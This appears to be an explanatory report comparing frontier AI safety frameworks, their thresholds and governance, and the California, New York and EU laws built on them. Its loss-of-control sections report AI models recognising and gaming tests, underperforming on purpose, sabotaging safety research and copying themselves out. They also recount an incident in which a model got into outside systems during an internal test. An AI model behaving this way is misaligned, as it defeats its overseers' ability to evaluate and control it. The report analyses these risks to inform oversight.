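# Frontier AI safety frameworks: what companies promise, how outsiders assess it, and whether expert reports change what developers do

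## What frontier AI safety frameworks are and where they came from

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models describes how it will test them for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds any. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models at any given time. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents cover a small number of extreme dangers. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that first proposed such frameworks, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common dangers were help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Some frameworks also cover loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction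 and people cannot readily correct or stop them.

Before training a model, a developer cannot know exactly what it will be able to do, and strong precautions cost money and get in the way of harmless uses. So in its framework, the company describes in advance which test results would call for which precautions, and it applies the stronger ones only when a model produces those results.

### The basic terms

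A *capability threshold* is a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, is a model that gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all anyone needs to run it). An *if-then commitment* links a threshold to safeguards. OpenAI's commitment is, in effect, that if a model reaches High, then it stays unreleased until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An if-then commitment to stop developing or deploying the model is a *pause commitment*.

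*Risk tolerance* is the most risk a developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. To use invented figures, a company might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, a filter that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests still lets one through.

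*Marginal risk* is the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has already released a free model that gives the same dangerous instructions, a second one adds little marginal risk, even if the total danger is high. Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline. A company that compares its models with whatever its competitors have released can loosen its standards as they loosen theirs. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so another developer's reckless release does not change the baseline.

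A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. A safety case for a chatbot might argue that public release is acceptable because novices with the model did no better at planning a weapon than novices with a search engine, and hired attackers failed to get past the filter. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic says its own system cards cover capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments. If a framework is like a building code, a system card is roughly like the inspection report on one house.

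### From one company to twelve

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later in May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies joined later.

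The number of published frameworks grew quickly after that. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati technology group G42 and the coding start-up Magic.

The twelve have less in common than that count suggests. All include safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's covers risks such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real problems but much less severe than a pandemic.

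### How the law took up a voluntary practice

Governments had reason to build on these documents because the companies had already worked out a format but nothing obliged them to stick to it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group of experts to propose an approach to frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 came out of that process and became law on 29 September 2025. According to the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers have made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

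SB 53 applies in full to a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and handles danger from models that only its own staff use. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

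California's law lets companies decide what to promise in their frameworks. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, but the law doesn't limit how high they can be. The law also requires each developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to do so. A developer may still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material modification.

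New York's law was originally stricter than California's but ended up nearly the same. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

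New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file a disclosure statement. The office can write further rules, including one that would require developers to send it their frameworks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general, Letitia James, had set up an enforcement unit.

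The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the Code is optional, and providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. Independent experts wrote the Code, and they could draw on companies' existing practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs measures in the safety chapter of the Code's third draft with relevant passages from companies' public documents.

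The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more substance than either American law. Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that states and justifies their criteria for accepting a risk. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, with an outline of the safeguards each would require. Signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must also disclose whether and how governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to go ahead. At least once every 12 months, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

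Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, but the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European public may therefore see little of a framework, while American readers may see all of it except redactions for trade secrets or security.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
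|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| After a change | Changelog with reasons; AI Office gets access within five business days | New text and justification public within 30 days | New text and justification public within 30 days |
| Publication | Summary, where necessary | Full text on the company's website, with limited redactions | Full text on the company's website, with limited redactions |
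| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start of duties | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Source of the text | Samwald and colleagues | AGORA | New York State Senate |

The year between the two European dates was a grace period. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules already applied to new models, but the European Commission could not yet demand information or order a recall. The American fines are small for companies of this size. Each state caps them per violation, so the total would depend largely on how a court counted violations.

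A weakness of California's SB 53 is that it contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation points this out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), adding that enforcement will therefore rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report violations, which makes whistleblowing a realistic route to enforcement. Illinois has since gone further with Senate Bill 315, which requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws.

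A federal law could still override all three state laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, as Cooley noted, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep two documents

Once a law requires a company to follow its framework, it matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new document to serve as the framework under the law, leaving their older one outside the law's scope.

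Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy and reflects its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

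OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on 28 May. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and presented the new *Frontier Governance Framework* as an application of it to specific regulatory duties. The new document is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the European Code.

The companies say they keep separate documents because the law's definitions differ from their own, and OpenAI's two documents support this. The Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, adopts figures close to California's, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, concerned far greater harm, with thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. The legal document covers harmful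 manipulation, one of four risks that the European Code requires every signatory to address, while METR's comparison lists the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The legal document also depends on the statutes' computing thresholds, unlike the Preparedness Framework. A single document that met every legal definition would be awkward for the people who run the tests to use.

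Another, less flattering explanation is that separating the two documents limits the companies' legal risk. Davis Polk, a law firm, warned that publishing a framework creates an additional source of compliance risk, because SB 53 makes developers comply with whatever practices their framework describes. A cautious lawyer would want the binding document to promise little more than the law demands, and would keep more ambitious pledges somewhere they could not lead to a fine. Neither company gives this as a reason, and it is compatible with the other explanation. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Whatever the motive, the way Anthropic divides its commitments means that this protection applies to the compliance framework, while the Responsible Scaling Policy can change without the 30-day notice and justification that the law requires.

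It is unclear whether the division would hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policies fit that description about as well as the compliance documents do. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that broke a promise in its voluntary policy while still advertising it could face a claim under that clause, even if a judge accepted that the policy was not its legal framework.

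## How the main frameworks work, step by step

In most frameworks, a company chooses which dangers to watch for, sets thresholds, tests its models against them, adds safeguards where needed, and then decides whether to go ahead. METR's list of common elements covers these steps and several supporting ones, such as protecting model weights, drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, setting conditions for halting, and updating the policy.

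Suppose a developer has trained but not yet released a model that could help someone with basic technical training, such as a recent science graduate, make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all planned for roughly this case, but their plans differ.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April. Meta replaced its 2025 Frontier AI Framework with a Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which reached version 2.1 in October 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the four current frameworks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching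 the framework's highest thresholds. OpenAI had not published a replacement by early December.

### Choosing the dangers

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses which dangers to track. It makes a danger a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the danger meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for frontier AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

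Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI studies some other dangers as "research categories", without setting High or Critical levels for them. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. The measurability rule is practical, since a threshold nobody can test for would never trigger anything. But it also means a danger can get weaker treatment just because it is hard to measure.

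Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misaligned models. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers fewer areas, with four rows for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic also sets a high bar for severity. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean things like threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

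Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, which is one of the largest differences between the companies. A model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help would reach Critical, OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, but would cross none of Anthropic's four thresholds.

The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't define in advance a level of hacking skill at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The company still has to address some autonomous cyberattacks in its separate compliance framework, because California's SB 53 counts them as catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Risk Reports can also cover dangers beyond the four in the table.

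### Setting the threshold

The first row of Anthropic's table covers the biological-weapons example. It applies to AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its High level for biology and chemistry, which concerns people with a similar background.

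The thresholds still differ in ways that could matter. Anthropic's covers an attack from start to finish, while OpenAI's covers only creating the weapon. A model that helped a graduate make something dangerous but not deploy it would reach OpenAI's threshold, but arguably not Anthropic's. OpenAI also uses its 2021 baseline, whereas Anthropic's first row gives no baseline, so it is unclear how to count help that people could already get elsewhere.

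Both companies have a further level for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if a model connected to equipment can carry out the whole process by itself. Anthropic's second row covers a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It assumes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, but would otherwise need to recruit such a specialist. The weapon would have to be one that could have consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

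Google DeepMind arranges its levels by severity of harm. A *critical capability level* is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to open a foreseeable path to severe harm. Since April 2026 the company has also had *tracked capability levels*, which cover significant but less than severe risks. Both kinds of level apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the critical level for these threats defined attackers by their resources (low to medium) rather than their education. A science graduate working alone would probably count under either definition.

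These definitions depend on words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", and none includes a number, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed the threshold. The decision therefore depends a lot on the tests and on who interprets them.

### Testing the model

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Biology experts develop the biology tests, which measure whether the model gives useful information and can work with relevant tools. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They also give it the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later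 find ways to get better performance from the model.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the example model has reached High, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's legal framework explains that some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them does not establish that a model has it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The legal framework has almost the same biology thresholds but calls High "Tier 2" and Critical "Tier 3", so the example model would reach a threshold in both documents.

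Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds for its critical levels. An alert is meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. If the example model set one off, the company would assess how close the model was to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which would usually involve safeguards. But if the company concluded that the risk was acceptable and the model was still far from the critical level, it could move the alert threshold. Moving it is sensible if the first alert was oversensitive, but this option means that an alert commits the company to little more than examining the model more closely.

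Google DeepMind does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new abilities that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk separately against the critical and tracked levels. It also covers outside testing and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed.

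Anthropic commits to much less about its tests. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it promises to publish its evidence and reasoning instead. Whether the example model has passed the threshold makes little difference, because the company already has protections designed for that threshold and plans to maintain or improve them.

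xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to the opposite extreme and relied on benchmark scores. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider with the same questions could check a rule like that. Its weakness is that it measures how often the finished product refuses, and a model could pass while still having the dangerous ability underneath. If someone then found a reliable way round the refusals, the score would offer little reassurance.

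### Applying safeguards

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. To justify the safeguards, it can argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its restrictions). It can also argue that monitoring would catch such users before they did too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

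Each claim needs evidence. For refusals, this might be how often hired attackers get past them and how much effort that takes. For monitoring, it might be how quickly staff have detected and stopped misuse. The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk. In the example, OpenAI could plausibly give the public a version that refuses questions about weapons and give vetted biologists fuller access.

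A company has to secure a model before release, because a thief could take the finished model from the company's own computers. The security controls for High models include strict limits on which employees have access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse at scale after release.

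At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Version 2 of the framework does not specify them, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity while it was still rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind separates security from what it calls deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring. It also prepares a safety case for a model at a critical level. Version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update. The name refers to a five-level scale for protecting model weights, developed by RAND, an American research organisation. The new standard is RAND's second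 level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

Google DeepMind can accept a model without meeting the recommended security level. It can decide that its security is adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. For misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so it could keep developing the example model and use it internally before the safeguards were ready.

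The companies also differ on what to do if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind considers marginal risk, among other factors, when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

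### Anthropic's three columns and its Roadmap

In its table, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The left column has the capability threshold, the middle one the company's own plan, and the right one its recommendation for every frontier developer. In shortened form, the two rows on weapons look like this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
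|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing "ASL-3" protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing scarce experts in the development of new weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; policy advice for governments | The same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers too, probably with security close to RAND's fourth level |

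ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that Anthropic already uses. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, gathers intelligence on threats, and has security controls against theft. Anthropic expects these measures to satisfy the recommendation in the right column for the example model, but says it can't guarantee this when attackers keep adapting.

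The columns differ more in the second row. Anthropic thinks a model that could help with new weapons would probably call for security near RAND's fourth level, but its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Someone who reads only the right-hand column could easily think Anthropic has promised more than it has.

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by arguing that one company can't make the world safe by itself. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is somewhat persuasive, especially for dangers that any sufficiently advanced model could create, but every company can make it about the others. Anthropic hopes that governments or independent bodies will eventually apply the recommendations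 to everyone.

Anthropic does make two promises that depend on its competitors. Both apply only if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no rival will have such a model soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every rival with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. The example model could be dangerous in biology but far from the AI research threshold, in which case neither promise would apply. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but that leaves the choice with the company.

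The middle column draws heavily on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as goals it will publicly grade itself on, not as hard commitments. It can change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals by April 2026, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects.

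One goal, set in February 2026, is directly relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could clearly have missed it, which makes it more useful than a general promise to improve, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

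### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms.

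In the biological-weapons example, the group might find that the safeguards are too weak and recommend more testing or a limited release. The chief executive could accept the remaining risk and release the model anyway. The board's Safety and Security Committee could then review the decision, and the full board could reverse it. The framework doesn't require either to approve a release beforehand. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive material, so an override would be hard to hide inside the company.

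Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They base it on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do and the safeguards in place. It then estimates the risk that remains and explains whether the benefits justify it.

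A Risk Report is broader than a system card because it covers the company's models together rather than a single launch. It also has to address absolute risk, so Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds relatively little to the risk from competitors' models. The reports don't coincide with releases. If Anthropic released the example model between reports and judged it significantly more capable than any model whose risks it had already analysed in public, it would have to publish a separate analysis.

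The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the company's directors. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This would apply if Anthropic justified releasing the example model mainly on the grounds that a rival had already released something similar.

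Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Crossing a biological threshold would not be enough to require a review. OpenAI's advisory group may seek independent opinions, and OpenAI promises third-party tests in some cases, when they are available and feasible. Reviewers can influence decisions at either company but can't block them.

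Google DeepMind also allows discretion. For example, its "appropriate governance function" can allow a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company says it may involve governments and other outsiders where appropriate.

### Meta's outcome-based method

In its 2025 framework, Meta described particular catastrophes and then asked what an attacker would need from a model to cause each one. In one scenario, known biological and chemical weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill.

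Meta sorted models by how much they would contribute to such a scenario. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry it out, and safeguards could not reduce the risk enough, the risk was critical and Meta promised to stop development. If the model gave significant help but not enough to complete the scenario, the risk was high. Meta would keep that model within a small research team and not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. It assessed models through tests and exercises with experts, and senior managers made the final decision.

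Meta's 2025 framework was strict in one respect, because significant help to an attacker was enough to block a release even if the attacker still could not carry out the attack. The word "uniquely" made the rule less strict, because Meta could argue that its model did not uniquely enable anything if a competitor's free model gave the same help. The Superintelligence Scaling Framework has since superseded the 2025 text, so these rules show how Meta first approached the problem, not what it commits to now.

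### The other published frameworks

METR's December 2025 count included seven more frameworks besides xAI's. They range from documents much like those above to ones closer to ordinary product safety. The table summarises the 2025 versions.

| Developer | Main dangers | How it rates a model |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four levels from low to critical; the top two call for stronger safeguards |
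| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | A critical threshold for each danger; no release beyond it without adequate safeguards |
| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | A risk score based on capability, intended use and autonomy |
| Cohere | Malicious use, and harmful outputs in business settings | Likelihood and severity of harm in the customer's setting |
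| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Capability thresholds tied to graded levels of safeguards and security |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | Regular tests, with safeguards that depend on the use and the level of risk |
| Magic | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication | A score on public coding tests triggers fuller tests for dangerous abilities |

Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Magic each had a threshold that could apply to the example model. Cohere mainly sells to businesses, and its framework was about whether a product is safe for a particular customer. That is a reasonable concern, but the framework gives little indication of what Cohere would do with a model that could help someone make a weapon.

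Magic used a model's programming skill as an early warning for other dangers, which saves effort while models are weak. This approach could miss a model that was poor at coding but unusually good at biology, although the two skills have tended to improve together in general-purpose models.

### Developers without a published framework

By mid-2026, four leading developers had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. They were the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. All four release powerful models whose weights anyone can download, so safeguards they leave out are difficult to add later. By signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had promised to publish a framework by February 2025.

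A company may have a framework without publishing it. Mistral signed the European Code of Practice, so European regulators may be able to read an unpublished Mistral framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the European Code, so neither requires them to have a framework.

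## What the frameworks say about loss of control

In the biological-weapons example, the danger comes from a person outside the company. The developer can test the model, build a filter, and release the model once the filter works. Loss of control is harder to handle this way because the model itself would take the harmful actions. The main worry is a *misaligned* model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a model might sabotage safety research, copy itself to outside computers, or influence the training of its successors.

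### Why if-then commitments fit this risk less well

An if-then commitment works best when the company can check whether a model has reached the threshold before anyone is in danger, which for misuse usually means before release. But a misaligned model could do damage while the company is still training it, testing it or using it to write code. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, sabotage is most plausible inside the major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the evidence about its own safety.

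Risks now emerge "during AI development itself", according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one example, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. A rule about releases could not have prevented this, because the model had not been released.

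Tests are also less reliable here. A model that doesn't know how to grow a pathogen will fail a biology test whatever its goals are. A test for misalignment measures how the model chooses to behave, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only until it ends. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and notes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

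Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but an if-then commitment assumes that the company knows in advance what to test for, and OpenAI found out by using the model.

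Misuse may also give more warning than loss of control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. That seems too optimistic about biology, where the first successful attack could be very large. Still, a misaligned model might have a reason to hide its early attempts to evade control, and withdrawing it from customers would not remove it from the company's own systems.

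### Thresholds for misaligned models

Outside assessors have given companies low scores for their safeguards against loss of control, and the frameworks contain few firm promises about them.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Such systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at a company that lets it run experiments, but not at one that uses it to draft emails.

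At this threshold, Anthropic mainly plans to disclose its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which each developer would make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The evidence could show that a model can't sabotage anything unnoticed, that it has no tendency to deceive people, or that internal restrictions and code reviews would limit the damage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

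The August Risk Report contains an argument of this kind. One of its central claims is that it is "very unlikely" that the models are severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic having noticed. Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

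Weaker pieces of evidence can reasonably be combined into a stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent. But a model that recognised tests could undermine the alignment assessment, and if earlier models had recognised tests too, Anthropic's experience with them would also be less reassuring. The fallback is weaker as well, because Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other measures would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have this kind of misalignment.

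OpenAI treats most of these dangers as research categories, including the ability to act for long periods without direction, to survive and replicate independently, and to undermine safeguards. For each, the Preparedness Framework lists a "potential response". For example, if a model might be deliberately underperforming on tests, OpenAI could look for a way to overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

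OpenAI's clearest requirement on misalignment appears under its cybersecurity category. Before OpenAI uses a model rated High in that category on a large scale internally, it must have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard. It requires this because a model that could hack skillfully and act independently for long periods might get past the restrictions and monitoring that all of OpenAI's other safety work depends on.

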